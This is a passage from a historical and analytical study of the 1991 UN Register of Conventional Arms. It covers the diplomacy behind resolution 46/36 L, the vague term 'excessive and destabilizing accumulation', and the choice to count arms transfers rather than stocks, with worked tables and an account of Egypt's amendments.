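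Hurd described three principles that the leaders called transparency, consultation and action. Transparency meant creating the UN register and being more open about the weapons that countries already held. Consultation meant comparing the tests that suppliers applied before approving a sale, and they were only beginning to learn one another's tests. Action to prevent disproportionate arsenals would follow. The French delegation agreed with the substance but did not want the G7 itself to become a regular monitor of arms transfers, and the leaders settled for a promise to give the subject their close attention. After the summit Major (1991) told the Commons that the register had received full support. The leaders had also agreed to consult on guidelines for conventional arms sales and to exercise restraint over weapons with advanced technology.

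British ministers treated the register as a British achievement. After the General Assembly approved it in December, Hurd told the Commons that it followed directly from Major's initiative of 8 April, according to Hansard. Major did bring the idea to heads of government, but Colombia and Italy had prompted the UN study more than two years earlier, and the experts were already considering a register in February. Other accounts give Japan a larger role. In an article that Laurance and colleagues reprint, Herbert Wulf describes the resolution as sponsored by Japan and co-sponsored by Western countries. Hendrik Wagenmakers, the Dutch diplomat who later chaired the 1992 panel, calls it a proposal by the European Community and Japan.

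Japan, which had an expert in the UN group, Hirohiko Otsuka, was a useful partner for the Europeans. Its policy ruled out nearly all arms exports, so other countries had little reason to suspect it of seeking a commercial advantage. Its support also made the draft look less like a project of the Western arms suppliers, which probably mattered in a committee made up mostly of developing countries.

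### Plans to limit arms sales

Other proposals from the same months would have restricted sales. On 29 May 1991, in a speech at the US Air Force Academy, Bush called for limits on arms supplies to the Middle East. He wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to agree on guidelines for sales of conventional weapons to the region, and to tell one another in advance about certain sales. According to Hansard, a British minister put the five countries' share of the world's arms exports at 85 per cent, so an effective agreement among them would have covered most of the trade without the agreement of other UN members.

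The Permanent Five talks began in Paris on 8 July. According to Hansard, Hogg told the Commons that the participants had agreed to develop guidelines for restraint in arms transfers, set up a mechanism for consulting and exchanging information, and support the register. At their next meeting, in London on 17 and 18 October, they adopted the guidelines, under which they would avoid sales likely to prolong a war, raise tension in a region or bring destabilizing weapons into it. Each government would apply the guidelines to its own exports.

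That left the participants without a common way of deciding which sales were destabilizing. Laurance and colleagues think this was a main reason the talks failed, since the suppliers found it hard to agree on a process for judging a transfer before the weapons arrived. A *Guardian* reporter had raised the same problem with Hurd in July, asking how governments would tell an adequate purchase from an excessive one. Hurd replied that they needed more information first, and that the main suppliers would then have to work out what level of arms went beyond self-defence and threatened the neighbours. The five governments could agree that Iraq had gone beyond that level because it had already invaded Kuwait. They had no comparable evidence about the next large customer, which was likely to be on friendly terms with at least one of them.

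According to Laurance and colleagues, the participants reached some agreement on the categories of weapons to discuss, but the talks foundered over whether to control transfers at order or at delivery. The timing determines whether one supplier's warning to the others is useful. A country that orders fighter aircraft may wait several years for them. If the seller gives notice when the customer signs the order, the other four suppliers have time to object, but they also learn who is buying, and a competitor may make a better offer. If the seller waits until delivery, it protects the contract, but by then it has built the aircraft and the customer has probably paid for much of the order.

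The UN experts gave some reasons why early notice is unwelcome. Recipients often require their suppliers to keep negotiations and purchases confidential. Some governments try to intervene before a company has quoted a price, because arms negotiations can build momentum. This is easier for a government that controls its own companies than for four rival governments whose companies are competing for the same order.

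Governments also had growing economic reasons to sell. The end of the cold war had cut orders from their own armed forces, and according to Laurance and colleagues, defence industries were pressing against any national or international controls. Exports keep production lines open for longer and lower the cost of each weapon, including those the home forces buy. The UN experts had noted a concern that the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, by reducing demand for arms there, might lead some countries with large arms industries to look harder for customers elsewhere.

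Many of those customers were in the Middle East. A CNN reporter asked Hurd whether the G7 had considered a temporary arms embargo on the whole region while a peace process got under way. He said the leaders had not discussed it and that it would be "far too sweeping", since countries such as Kuwait were entitled to rebuild the armed forces they had lost. An Israeli radio journalist asked how the declaration fitted with Britain's suggestion the week before that the Community lift its arms embargo on Syria, which had joined the coalition against Iraq. Hurd saw no discrepancy and told the reporters that nothing in the declaration implied new bans in the Middle East or anywhere else. The G7 had promised only to agree on guidelines.

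China stopped attending the Permanent Five talks in the autumn of 1992, after Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. In 1993 Laurance and colleagues described the talks as stalled. The sale shows how little the guidelines bound the participants. Washington regarded the aircraft as defensive, while Beijing saw the sale as an intervention in what it considered its own territory, and the guidelines did not settle which of them was right.

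### Why a register looked safer

In a 1993 article reprinted in the same volume, Laurance argues that these plans helped the register by making it look safe. Arms-importing countries had long feared that the industrial states would combine to deny them the means to defend themselves. The Permanent Five talks gave them grounds for this fear, because five sellers were discussing, with no buyer present, which purchases were too large. The UN experts had also noted that a buyer can be left with very few suppliers when some refuse to sell for political reasons and others coordinate their policies. A register would not restrict the choice of suppliers. Importers would report on the same terms as exporters, and the experts had begun their conclusions by recognising the right of states to acquire arms for their defence, including from abroad.

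Arms companies protested against even the idea of export controls, and Laurance thinks the governments of exporting countries found some comfort in a register as a first step. Because it would cover only past deliveries, it could not stop a sale or alert a competitor to a contract. Governments could also cite the register when critics asked what they had done since the war. Laurance adds that the register made the arms trade more legitimate, because a government that published a transfer was in effect declaring that it did not consider the transfer destabilizing.

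Exporters also needed the importers' cooperation. The UN experts expected most suppliers to give details of a sale only if the customer agreed, which was one reason they wanted both sides to report. Russia later planned to ask all its customers for permission before publishing their purchases. Under a scheme run by the sellers alone, like the one the permanent members were discussing, sellers would have had to either offend their customers or publish little.

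Laurance infers these motives from the order of events, and officials rarely admit in public that they prefer a measure because it is weak. Hurd's answers in London fit the argument well, since he recommended the register and ruled out bans in the same hour. If Laurance is right, many governments may have backed the register because it did not require them to sell or buy fewer weapons, so their support is little evidence that they were willing to do so.

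Several developing countries that imported arms revived an objection from 1925, that the scheme covered arms transfers but not production, and the sponsors had to change the text before it could pass.

### The joint draft and the United States

The Twelve and Japan tabled their draft resolution in the First Committee in autumn 1991. In a written answer recorded in Hansard, Major linked the draft to the G7 declaration, which had called for the early adoption of a register. The draft put the register at UN headquarters under the Secretary-General and asked governments for information every year. Major said, as he had in April, that the register should let the international community follow the arms buildup of any one country. The experts, who had worked on the subject for eighteen months, expected a register of transfers to give only an "indication" of an excessive buildup, and they suggested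 adding information on holdings and procurement later.

The United States joined the sponsors late, and Wulf says it did so only once it was clear that the Assembly would approve the register. He gives two reasons for its earlier reluctance. American officials considered the controls other countries proposed undesirable, and believed the controls they wanted, on Soviet exports, were not negotiable. They also regarded a register as a rhetorical exercise with little bearing on real arms control.

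This account needs some qualification, because the United States had not publicly opposed the register. Its expert had joined the unanimous report, and Bush had endorsed the idea by mid-July. The reluctance seems to have been about putting its name to a particular text. By waiting, Washington avoided defending the draft against the developing countries' objections and could still join the winning side. The delay also left a group of medium-sized exporters and a country that exported almost no arms to lead the negotiations on the register, while the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, gave priority to the Permanent Five talks.

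Hurd acknowledged in December that Britain, one of the register's main sponsors, lacked the legal powers to make its exporters and importers disclose the information the register would need. He promised legislation early in the next Parliament.

The First Committee approved the resolution by a large majority on 15 November, according to Hansard, four weeks after the permanent members adopted their guidelines in London.

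## What "excessive and destabilizing accumulation" meant

The First Committee approved the draft in November, and the General Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 46/36 L. In it the Assembly declared its determination to prevent the "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms", a general term for the danger that Iraq had posed. Governments did not agree on how to recognise such an accumulation before it led to war. The vagueness probably helped the text to pass, because exporters, importers and their neighbours could all accept the phrase without condemning any particular purchase.

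### The wording and its safeguards

The UN General Assembly resolution *Transparency in Armaments* (1991) uses the phrase three times. In the preamble, the Assembly calls "excessive and destabilizing arms build-ups" a threat to peace because they aggravate tensions and conflicts. In operative paragraph 2, it declares its determination to prevent such accumulation of arms, "including conventional arms". In paragraph 12, it asks the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, to take up the problem as soon as possible, along with holdings and procurement through national production.

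An "accumulation" is all the weapons that the process of buildup leaves in an arsenal, wherever they came from. Paragraph 12 supports this broad reading, and the words "including conventional arms" mean that paragraph 2 also covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Register covers much less, as the Assembly acknowledged by calling it "a first step".

The government experts had used both a looser and a stricter version of the phrase a few months earlier. In the United Nations study they wrote that governments should avoid buildups that were excessive "or" destabilizing, and a little later that a register would give an indication of buildups that were "manifestly" excessive "and" destabilizing. The conjunction matters because a rich country with no enemies nearby could buy far more tanks than it needs without frightening anyone, while a small country could alarm a whole region with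 a dozen long-range missiles that it might reasonably want for its defence. Other governments could object to both purchases under "or", but to neither under "and", which the Assembly chose. Diplomats may not have weighed the words this closely, but a government that feared interference would have preferred the narrower version. The Assembly also dropped "manifestly", the only word that suggested a standard, because it implied that the excess should be obvious.

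"Excessive" can mean more than a country needs for its defence or more than it can afford. The Assembly had both in mind, since it mentioned the harm that arms transfers can do to economic and social development. The Register helps only with the first meaning, because the reports countries submit do not include prices. Laurance and colleagues attribute the omission to the Register's focus on offensive military capability.

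The Assembly balanced its aim with safeguards for buyers. It also said in paragraph 2 that governments must take account of the "legitimate security needs of States" and of undiminished security at the lowest possible level of armaments. Undiminished security, a principle from the 1978 special session, means that no state should become less safe because of a disarmament measure. In paragraph 3 the Assembly reaffirmed Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence against armed attack. Article 51 does not mention buying weapons, but the Assembly inferred from it that states have a right to acquire arms for self-defence. Paragraph 5 calls on all members to exercise "due restraint" in arms exports and imports, and each government decides how much restraint is due.

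These safeguards leave the buyer as the main judge of its own needs, though its neighbours may judge those needs differently. The experts thought that arms transfers could make a region more stable if they did not exceed "reasonable security requirements", but warned that a state's efforts to meet what it regards as its requirements can lead others in the region to arm. Even a sale that the supplier intends to be stabilizing can raise tension, because a neighbour may in good faith see as excessive what the buyer sees as reasonable.

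A numerical limit might have settled such disputes, but the resolution has none. The figures in its annex define which weapons to count. A tank, for example, must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes. They do not indicate how many tanks are too many, either in absolute terms or relative to a neighbour's force, a country's population or its income. The Assembly also did not create a procedure for deciding this. It asked the Secretary-General to maintain the Register, and the 1992 panel made clear that his staff would file and distribute the returns without checking them.

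In 1990, governments in Europe had agreed on a treaty that set ceilings for tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The treaty covered two established alliances facing each other across one continent, and their members also accepted inspections. They did not have to define "excessive", since they had to remove any tank above the ceiling. The Assembly was writing for more than 160 countries with hundreds of different rivalries, and no single ceiling would have suited India, Kuwait and Peru. A test might have used a ratio like Hurd's comparison of Iraq's tanks with those of Britain and France, but neither country bordered Iraq, as Iran did.

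### How published figures could slow a buildup

The experts favoured publishing data because it would reduce uncertainty. A government that does not know what a neighbour is buying may overestimate it and buy more weapons in response, and the neighbour may then do the same. Published figures could prevent the initial overestimate. The experts wrote that openness could therefore "dampen" arms races fuelled by misperceptions, and that it would help each government assess how many weapons it needed.

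An invented example shows when this works. Country A keeps its number of tanks secret. Its neighbour B has 150 and feels safe with half as many as A, because defending is easier than attacking. B's intelligence service estimates that A has between 200 and 600. If B plans for the worst case, it wants 300 tanks and buys 150 more. If B plans for the midpoint, 400, it wants 200 and buys 50 more. The table shows what B does in each case if A publishes nothing, or publishes a true figure of 300 or 600 that B believes.

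| A's published figure | B buys if it would otherwise plan for 600 | B buys if it would otherwise plan for 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 50 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 150 | 150 |

If A has 300 tanks, publication saves B from buying tanks it does not need. If A has 600, publication makes no difference to a cautious B, which had already assumed the worst, but leads a less cautious B to buy 100 more tanks than it otherwise would have. The effect depends on whether governments usually overestimate or underestimate their rivals. The experts' argument depends on overestimates being common. This is plausible, since military planners have good reason to fear having too few weapons, but the experts gave no evidence of how often it happens.

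Suppose A has 300 tanks, B has 150, and A feels safe only with twice as many as B. If B buys another 150 out of caution, A will want 600. B's worst estimate of A's force will then have come true because B acted on it. The ratio will still be two to one, at twice the expense. Publishing A's figure at the start would have kept the two countries at 300 and 150, which is close to what the Assembly meant by undiminished security at the lowest possible level of armaments.

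The Register provides less than this example requires, because states report only a year's transfers to it, not their total holdings. Suppose B's range is 200 to 600 because it believes A began the year with 200 to 500 tanks and then imported up to 100. A's return now shows 50 imports. B's range narrows to between 250 and 550, and a cautious B buys 125 tanks instead of 150. Most of B's original uncertainty was about the tanks A already had. The experts thought simple measures might be enough to inform the public, but that building confidence between states would need more detailed ones. They still recommended starting with a simple register.

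They called the experience of openness so far "overwhelmingly positive" and gave examples, mostly from East-West relations. The 1986 Stockholm agreement on reporting military activities had made the 1990 treaty easier to reach, and visits to chemical weapons plants had helped the talks on banning those weapons. These examples are real, but they favour the argument. The United States and the Soviet Union were improving their relations in those years, which probably encouraged openness as much as openness improved relations. Both sides also accepted inspections, which the Register does not have.

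The experts admitted that publication could have the opposite effect. They wrote that governments would be unlikely to hold back if the data showed only that a potentially hostile country was acquiring a much stronger force. They added later that information might in some cases lead states to seek more arms than they would have otherwise, as happens to the relaxed B in the table. They argued that the data could still be useful then if it led to action against the imbalance, but they did not propose a body to take that action. They mentioned a consultative commission only as a longer-term possibility, and only to resolve discrepancies between reports.

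Publication also carries a risk for the country that publishes. Chalmers and Greene, in a 1993 paper that Laurance and colleagues reprint, point out that militarily weak states rely more than strong ones on deceit and uncertainty. They suggest that if the Soviet Union had exchanged detailed data on its nuclear forces in the 1950s, the United States might have become more confident that it could destroy those forces in a first strike. In the example, A may have only 200 tanks and be safe because B believes it could have 600. The experts tried to limit this danger by excluding the precise location and performance of weapons from what governments should disclose, but publishing a low number can still reveal weakness.

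Chalmers and Greene also warn that governments may rely too much on what they can count. They may underrate a well-trained force with few weapons, or feel safe because the published numbers are low when the important activity is in areas those numbers don't cover. Iraq's machine tools and nuclear programme would have been examples of such activity.

The Assembly hoped in its preamble to reduce misperceptions about the "intentions of States", but the number of tanks a state has reveals little about its intentions. Before August 1990, governments had a fair idea of Iraq's forces but misjudged what Saddam Hussein would do with them. The experts argued that willingness to publish is itself a signal, since a government that volunteers information shows that it is ready to discuss its neighbours' worries. This may be true of governments trying to calm a rival, but a government planning an attack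 could also file an accurate return and might even find it useful.

### Early warning and judgement after delivery

The experts hoped that publication would encourage restraint as well as better estimates. They noted a common assumption that a government might drop a sale if it expected a bad public reaction. Openness, they added, could also reassure governments showing restraint that others were not exploiting it. The first effect depends on a public that can criticise its rulers, which the main Western suppliers had and Iraq did not. The second requires nearly all competing suppliers to report, since one missing report can hide that a competitor made the sale the restrained government gave up.

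They wrote, more modestly, that timely information on transfers could supplement other arrangements that warn states of dangerous developments. The resolution does not mention early warning, but Wagenmakers, who chaired the 1992 panel, later called the Register a unique early warning tool with great potential, provided that states used it.

The timetable weakened the claim, because under the resolution, returns for 1992 were not due until 30 April 1993. The UN would learn of a tank delivered on 2 January 1992 almost sixteen months later, and of one delivered on 31 December four months later. Member states could consult the returns at any time, but the Secretary-General did not publish the first set until the autumn of 1993. If the same rules had applied in 1990, weapons that reached Iraq that spring would have appeared in returns due two months after its defeat.

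A yearly record is better suited to slow developments. Armies take years to accumulate thousands of tanks and need time to train crews after the weapons arrive, so a neighbour could notice a run of large imports before the arsenal was complete. The experts had listed several points at which a transfer could be reported, from the signing of the contract to the time when the recipient could use the weapons. They thought the prospect of publicity might change behaviour even when the publicity came late. The Assembly chose to record past deliveries, which offered the least warning of the next purchase.

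Laurance and colleagues regard this choice as a principle of the Register. In their view, people can judge whether an accumulation is excessive and destabilizing only in context and after the event. For example, a country that orders 100 tanks may be replacing 100 that it is about to scrap, or it may be doubling its force beside a disputed border. By the time the tanks arrive, its neighbour may have signed a peace treaty with it or ordered 200 tanks of its own. A government that had to approve or reject the order in advance would have to predict all this, and the buyer's friends and enemies would make different predictions.

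The argument explains why governments avoided judging orders, but it fits poorly with their promise to prevent accumulations, because a judgement made after delivery can only influence later shipments. Such a judgement may still be useful when shipments continue for years, as they did to Iraq, if some government is willing to say publicly that the total has become too large and to stop selling. Neither the resolution nor the panel's rules required anyone to say so.

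Judging transfers after delivery also fits Laurance's view that the Register makes the arms trade more legitimate. He adds that a failure to report may suggest that a government regards a transfer as destabilizing. If so, the Register distinguishes transfers mainly by whether they were declared, rather than by their size. A buyer could report 1,000 new tanks and claim credit for openness, while a poor country that forgot to return a form would look suspicious.

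Publication at least lets others ask about the 1,000 tanks. Wagenmakers hoped that governments would use the official figures to raise concerns with each other in private talks. He also imagined a future consultative mechanism in which participants would analyse the data together and discuss excessive buildups that might be developing. In a 1993 paper, Ian Anthony, who led SIPRI's project on arms transfers, argued that officials would make few public judgements, because governments are constrained in what they say about one another and the UN must be sensitive to all its members. Outside researchers would therefore have to put the returns in context. Anthony was describing his own institute's work, but his point about diplomats is fair. Researchers can identify a dangerous buildup, but they have no power to refuse an export licence.

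### Later attempts at a definition

The permanent members of the Security Council tried to write rules for arms sellers before the Assembly voted, but their London guidelines of October 1991 used the word "destabilizing" without explaining it. Hansard (1991) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 28 November that the five governments had also promised to inform each other about transfers to the Middle East. According to Hansard, the European Community's governments were still discussing how to apply their own June criteria when the First Committee approved the draft.

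The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which then included almost all European states, the United States and Canada, adopted similar principles in 1993. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, its members were to avoid transfers that would "introduce destabilizing military capabilities into a region" or that served purposes other than the recipient's legitimate defence and security needs. The 1991 resolution had paired the same two ideas, and neither document set out a way to measure them.

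The 1992 panel debated which weapons were offensive, since the Register was meant to record those most useful for a surprise attack. Laurance and colleagues write that the panel could not agree on a working definition of "offensive", and that most analysts throughout history have also failed to find one. Wagenmakers acknowledged that it was hard to tell defensive transfers from provocative ones, but thought that governments might one day reach regional agreements on what was clearly excessive or destabilizing, much as the Europeans had done with their ceilings. In an assessment of the Register, the Japanese diplomat Mitsuro Donowaki (1995) treats the prevention of excessive and destabilizing buildups as part of the Register's third objective, restraint, after wide participation and accurate information.

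The most detailed attempt at a definition came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states, including most large arms exporters, that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In its founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), the members aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" through openness and greater responsibility in transfers. They promised to pursue this aim through their national policies. They left out "excessive", so they did not have to show that a buyer had more than it required.

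In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a paper on how to recognize a potentially destabilizing accumulation, which they amended in 2004 and 2011. The Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) reprints it. The paper consists mainly of questions about the buyer's motives, the balance of forces in its region, its political and economic position, and the effect of the new equipment. The questions include whether the accumulation is a proportionate response to a threat, and whether neighbours would want to match it, could counter it, or might feel compelled to strike first in a crisis. Another is whether the actual balance of forces justifies a neighbour's fear, which allows for misperception. The members also note that a weapon that is harmless by itself may become destabilizing in combination with others.

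These questions are much more useful to a licensing official than the 1991 phrase. They cover training, morale and spare parts, which a count of tanks would miss, and weapons that a state builds at home as well as those it imports. But the list does not show how to turn the answers into a decision. For example, it includes the percentage of national income that a state spends on its forces, but not what percentage would be too high. The members stated that the list was neither exhaustive nor binding and that its elements had no fixed order of priority. Each government still decides on its own exports.

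Iraq in 1984, at war with a neighbour it had invaded, would have looked alarming on many of these points. But France could have answered that Iraq was facing a larger country, and that an Iraqi defeat would have been worse for the region than the lease of a few Super Etendards. The Wassenaar paper would not have required France to say more, and another member that disagreed could not have stopped the aircraft.

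## Why the Register counts transfers and not stocks or production

The Assembly opposed excessive accumulation of arms from any source, but it asked governments to report only weapons that crossed a border. This favoured states that made their own weapons. Importing countries had raised that objection in 1925, governments raised it again in 1976, and Egypt put it to the First Committee in writing in November 1991, the day before the vote. The sponsors would not include stocks and production in the yearly request, and the Assembly instead referred those subjects to two groups of experts and to the disarmament negotiators in Geneva.

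### Buyers and builders

Two hypothetical neighbouring countries each own 500 tanks. One has no tank factory and imports 100 tanks a year. The other builds 400 a year, exports 50 and keeps 350. Both report every transfer accurately, and neither scraps a tank for ten years. The table shows how many tanks each army has and how many of them appear in the Register.

| End of year | Importer's tanks | In the Register | Producer's tanks | In the Register |
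|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 100 | 850 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,250 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

After ten years, the returns cover two-thirds of the importer's tanks and none of the producer's own. The 500 tanks the producer reported over the decade were all exports.

Scrapping old tanks makes the contrast greater. If the importer scraps 50 of its original tanks each year, none are left after ten years, and its tank force is exactly the 1,000 tanks it has reported. A rival could learn the size of that force by adding up ten forms, but could not work out how many tanks the producer had from any number of the producer's forms.

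The figures would also mislead a casual reader, because the smaller army would look like the one arming. Newspapers would report every year that the importer had bought another 100 tanks and list the producer among the suppliers.

The Register counts transfers, not stocks or production, because each entry then describes the forces of the state that received the weapons. A producer that reports selling 50 tanks to another country discloses something about that country's army but nothing about its own.

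Counting transfers makes the Register less voluntary for importers than it appears, because exporters report the same sales. Saudi Arabia sent no return for 1992, but Laurance and colleagues constructed one for it from its suppliers' reports. The exporters that reported accounted for almost all of that year's trade, while the importers that reported accounted for only about 65 per cent, so many importers that stayed silent had their purchases published anyway. An importer can ask its suppliers not to report a sale, but they may report it anyway. If a country declines to reveal how many tanks it has built for itself, there is no supplier's report to fill the gap.

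Some importers could become producers through licensed production, in which a country pays for a foreign design and builds the weapon in its own factories, as India did with Soviet T-72 tanks. SIPRI's list for 1992 contained 418 deals for weapons of the types the Register covers, and 78 of them, almost a fifth, were for licensed production. The Register leaves out the weapons built under these deals because they never cross a border. A government that disliked publicity could in principle buy the plans instead of the tanks. Few would build a tank factory for that reason alone, given the cost, but the rule favoured countries that already had some industry over poorer ones that had none.

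The UN General Assembly described the Register as "universal and non-discriminatory", and every government does receive the same form and request. The objectors cared about the effect, which differs greatly between a state that buys its weapons abroad and one that builds them. Effect seems the better test for a confidence-building measure. An importer next to a hostile producer would give up information about its forces and receive none in exchange, which seems unlikely to make it feel safer.

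The objection that counting only transfers favors countries that make their own weapons was weakest in the Gulf, the region that had prompted the Register. Iraq, Iran, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia all bought most of their heavy weapons abroad in the 1980s, so counting transfers would have affected them roughly equally. The objection was stronger in South Asia, where India had a much larger arms industry than Pakistan, and between Israel, which built its own Merkava tanks, and Egypt, which imported most of its tanks.

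Leaving out national procurement also mattered less where the producer was already open. The United States published in its defence budget how many tanks and aircraft it planned to buy, so excluding American procurement from the Register hid very little. The Soviet Union and China had published far less. A rule covering national procurement would have required the most new disclosure from secretive producers, the governments least likely to report.

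### Why the sponsors began with transfers

The best argument for counting only transfers is that other governments can check them. The exporter and the importer can each report a transfer independently, so if the exporter reports 100 tanks and the importer 60, anyone can see the discrepancy and ask about it. Only the owner reports a stock of weapons, so no other report would contradict a state that has 600 tanks and declares 300. The same is true of a state that understates how many weapons its own factories have delivered.

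The argument is sound in principle, but in the first year the matching report from the other government was usually missing. Laurance and colleagues counted 192 entries in the returns for 1992, and only 51 had one. In most of the remaining cases, the other government had not taken part or had not listed the transfer. Even then, readers had a report from a government other than the weapons' owner, which a declaration of holdings would not provide. The involvement of a second government also explains the importers' complaint. It lets others check what a state buys, while a state that builds its own weapons controls all the information about them.

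Transfers are also easier to define than stocks or production. A delivery happens on a particular day, and both the exporter and the importer have paperwork for it. Counting stocks requires rules on whether to include tanks that are in storage, in a training school, waiting to be scrapped or owned by a national guard. Counting production requires a rule on whether a tank counts when the government orders it, when it leaves the factory or when the army accepts it.

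Governments had recently solved many of these problems. The drafters of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had to decide which weapons counted towards its ceilings, and when. The annex to resolution 46/36 L defines a tank by the same minimum weight and gun calibre as the treaty. The sponsors thus used a definition written for counting arsenals to count deliveries. The League's yearbooks had also covered both armies and the arms trade. Problems of definition were probably a reason to delay counting stocks, but not to leave them out for good.

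Speed was a better reason to count transfers. The annex to the resolution set the Register's starting date at 1 January 1992, 23 days after the Assembly's vote. Governments could count deliveries from that day while experts settled the details during the year. The UN experts had already studied transfers but had no comparable study of holdings. Outside Europe, there were no agreed rules for counting arsenals and no inspectors, and a panel that had to produce both for 166 countries might have argued for years.

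The political argument, made by Ian Anthony of SIPRI in his preface to Laurance and colleagues, was that governments would not accept more. He wrote that critics had to choose "between a voluntary, limited register and no register at all". By then it was 1993, the limited register already existed, and nobody had tested his claim by putting a wider one to a vote. The history gives him some support, since the 1976 study failed even though it was extended to production.

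The sponsors' own position was more awkward than this argument suggests. Twenty-two states had signed the 1990 treaty, and all of them except the United States were sponsoring the register draft by 13 November. They had therefore accepted that governments can declare their holdings without endangering themselves. Under the treaty, however, each state received the same information from its rivals, inspectors could check it, and the figures went to other governments and not to the public. A UN register of holdings would have obliged them to disclose their arsenals to the whole world and receive unverified figures, or none, in return. This was a respectable reason for caution, but an importer could reply that the sponsors were asking it to accept much the same terms for its purchases.

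### Three days in the First Committee

The sponsors, led by the European Community and Japan, first circulated their text as draft resolution L.18. The UN General Assembly catalogue lists 28 sponsors for a revised version dated 13 November 1991. They included all twelve members of the European Community, the Soviet Union and five other eastern European states, along with Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden, Austria, Turkey, Canada and Japan.

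The United States had not yet sponsored the draft. Bolivia and Venezuela were the only Latin American sponsors, and there were none from Africa or the Arab world. Colombia, which had helped start the UN study in 1988, was not a sponsor either. The sponsors were mostly industrial states, many of which made their own weapons.

Egypt submitted its amendments the next day. In these amendments, which appear in the UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1991), Egypt proposed a "comprehensive, universal, non-discriminatory and voluntary" register. It would cover production and stockpiles, international transfers, delivery systems and the transfer of armaments technology, all with equal standing from the start. Egypt's term "production" is wider than the final resolution's "procurement through national production" because it also covers weapons that a factory builds for export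 or has not yet sold.

Egypt also wanted to change how the register would begin. Under its proposal, the Secretary-General would consult the UN's regional groups when setting up the panel of experts, so African, Asian and Latin American governments would have had a say in its membership. The panel would take account of states' security interests and of "regional factors". Governments would send information only after the Assembly had considered the panel's report in the autumn of 1992, and Egypt set no date for the first returns.

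Under a further amendment, the panel was to recommend by the autumn of 1993 how the register could include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as new weapons still in research and development. Egypt's motive was probably Israel, which other governments widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Israel had built these weapons at home, so they would never appear in a register of transfers, even one that covered every kind of weapon. The Committee had already voted on a separate text about Israeli nuclear armament on 13 November. About as many states abstained as voted for it, so Egypt could not count on a majority for a tougher line.

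Egypt wanted to delete paragraphs 12 to 15 of the sponsors' draft. In the final resolution, these paragraphs refer holdings, production, technology and weapons of mass destruction to the Conference on Disarmament. Egypt wanted action on all four subjects, but it probably preferred to have them in the register itself, where a majority of the Assembly could decide. The Conference had only about forty members and took decisions by consensus, so any one of them could stop an agreement.

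Egypt's amendments would have made the register broader but weaker. They asked for much more information, but they also inserted the word "voluntary", removed the starting date and only invited states to report. Egypt may have hoped to wreck the scheme by making it too broad for the arms producers to accept. It seems unlikely to have expected the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to register weapons still in their laboratories. Alternatively, Egypt may have wanted equal treatment and cared less about how strict the register was. Its later conduct fits this second explanation better, because it voted for the resolution in December and was one of the few Middle Eastern states to report its exports and imports for 1992.

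The Committee settled the matter on Friday 15 November. The UN General Assembly's *Reports of the First Committee on Agenda Items 47 to 68* (1991), which lists what happened to each draft, records a vote on the sponsors' revised text "as orally revised". This means that a sponsor read changes aloud in the meeting and delegates voted on the amended text without waiting for a new document. The report lists "no action taken" on Egypt's amendments, so the Committee never voted on them. Amendments usually end this way because the two sides have compromised or because the country proposing them has decided not to force a vote it would lose. Egypt voted in favour three weeks later, which suggests that it had received enough to drop its amendments.

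The final text, resolution 46/36 L, contains weaker versions of several things Egypt had asked for, although the sponsors may have offered some of them before 14 November. The Secretary-General chose the panel himself but had to respect equitable geographical representation. The panel had to report on adding holdings and national procurement. Paragraph 13 lists technology and weapons of mass destruction as subjects for the Conference on Disarmament. Its phrase "the transfer of high technology with military applications" is also the title of a separate text that the Committee had adopted without a vote on 12 November. The resolution does not contain the word "voluntary", which Egypt had wanted, but reporting is still voluntary because the Assembly can only recommend it.

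Other countries besides Egypt had reasons to object. Pakistan bought most of its major weapons abroad, and a list of transfers would have shown more of its forces than of India's. Argentina also relied largely on imports for its heaviest weapons. Brazil had its own arms industry and had sold weapons to Iraq, so a register would expose its sales as well as its purchases. All three voted for the resolution in December. Cuba abstained. It had more to lose from a transfer register than almost any other state, because it had received its weapons from the Soviet Union, often as gifts, while its main adversary, the United States, built nearly all of its own. These are inferences from each country's position, and a government may have had other reasons for its vote.

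### What the objectors received

The concessions are spread over several paragraphs of the resolution, and each sends the problem to a different place.

| Subject | Paragraph | What the Assembly did | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings and national procurement | 7 and 10 | Invited states to add them as background information | With each yearly return |
| Early expansion of the Register | 8 | Asked the 1992 panel how to add them, and further types of weapon | Autumn 1992 |
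| Review after two years | 11 | Asked for governments' views and a new expert report | Views by 30 April 1994, decision that autumn |
| Accumulation of arms, including holdings and production | 12 | Asked the Conference on Disarmament to work on openness | "As soon as possible" |
| Military technology and weapons of mass destruction | 13 | Asked the Conference on Disarmament to work on openness | None |

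Paragraph 7 made the largest formal concession to the objectors. It defines the Register as including data on transfers "as well as information provided by Member States" on holdings, procurement through national production and relevant policies, so stocks and production were nominally part of the Register from the beginning. But paragraph 10 only invited states to send whatever background information they had available, which the Secretary-General would file and show to other member states on request. The annex defines seven categories of weapon for transfers but provides no categories or form for the background information. A government could accept the invitation by listing every tank by model or by describing its defence policy in a page of prose.

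The deadline in paragraph 8 came too early to be of much use. The panel had to report in the autumn of 1992 on expanding the Register, months before the first returns were due at the end of April 1993. It could say how expansion might work, but it had no evidence of how governments would report transfers, or whether they would report them at all. Producers that wanted to wait could reasonably argue that the Register should first be shown to work.

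The more serious test was in paragraph 11, which called for experts to review the Register in 1994 "with a view to a decision" by the Assembly that autumn. Governments had to send their views on the first two years by 30 April 1994, the day the second year's returns were due, so they would have only the first year's returns to read when judging both years.

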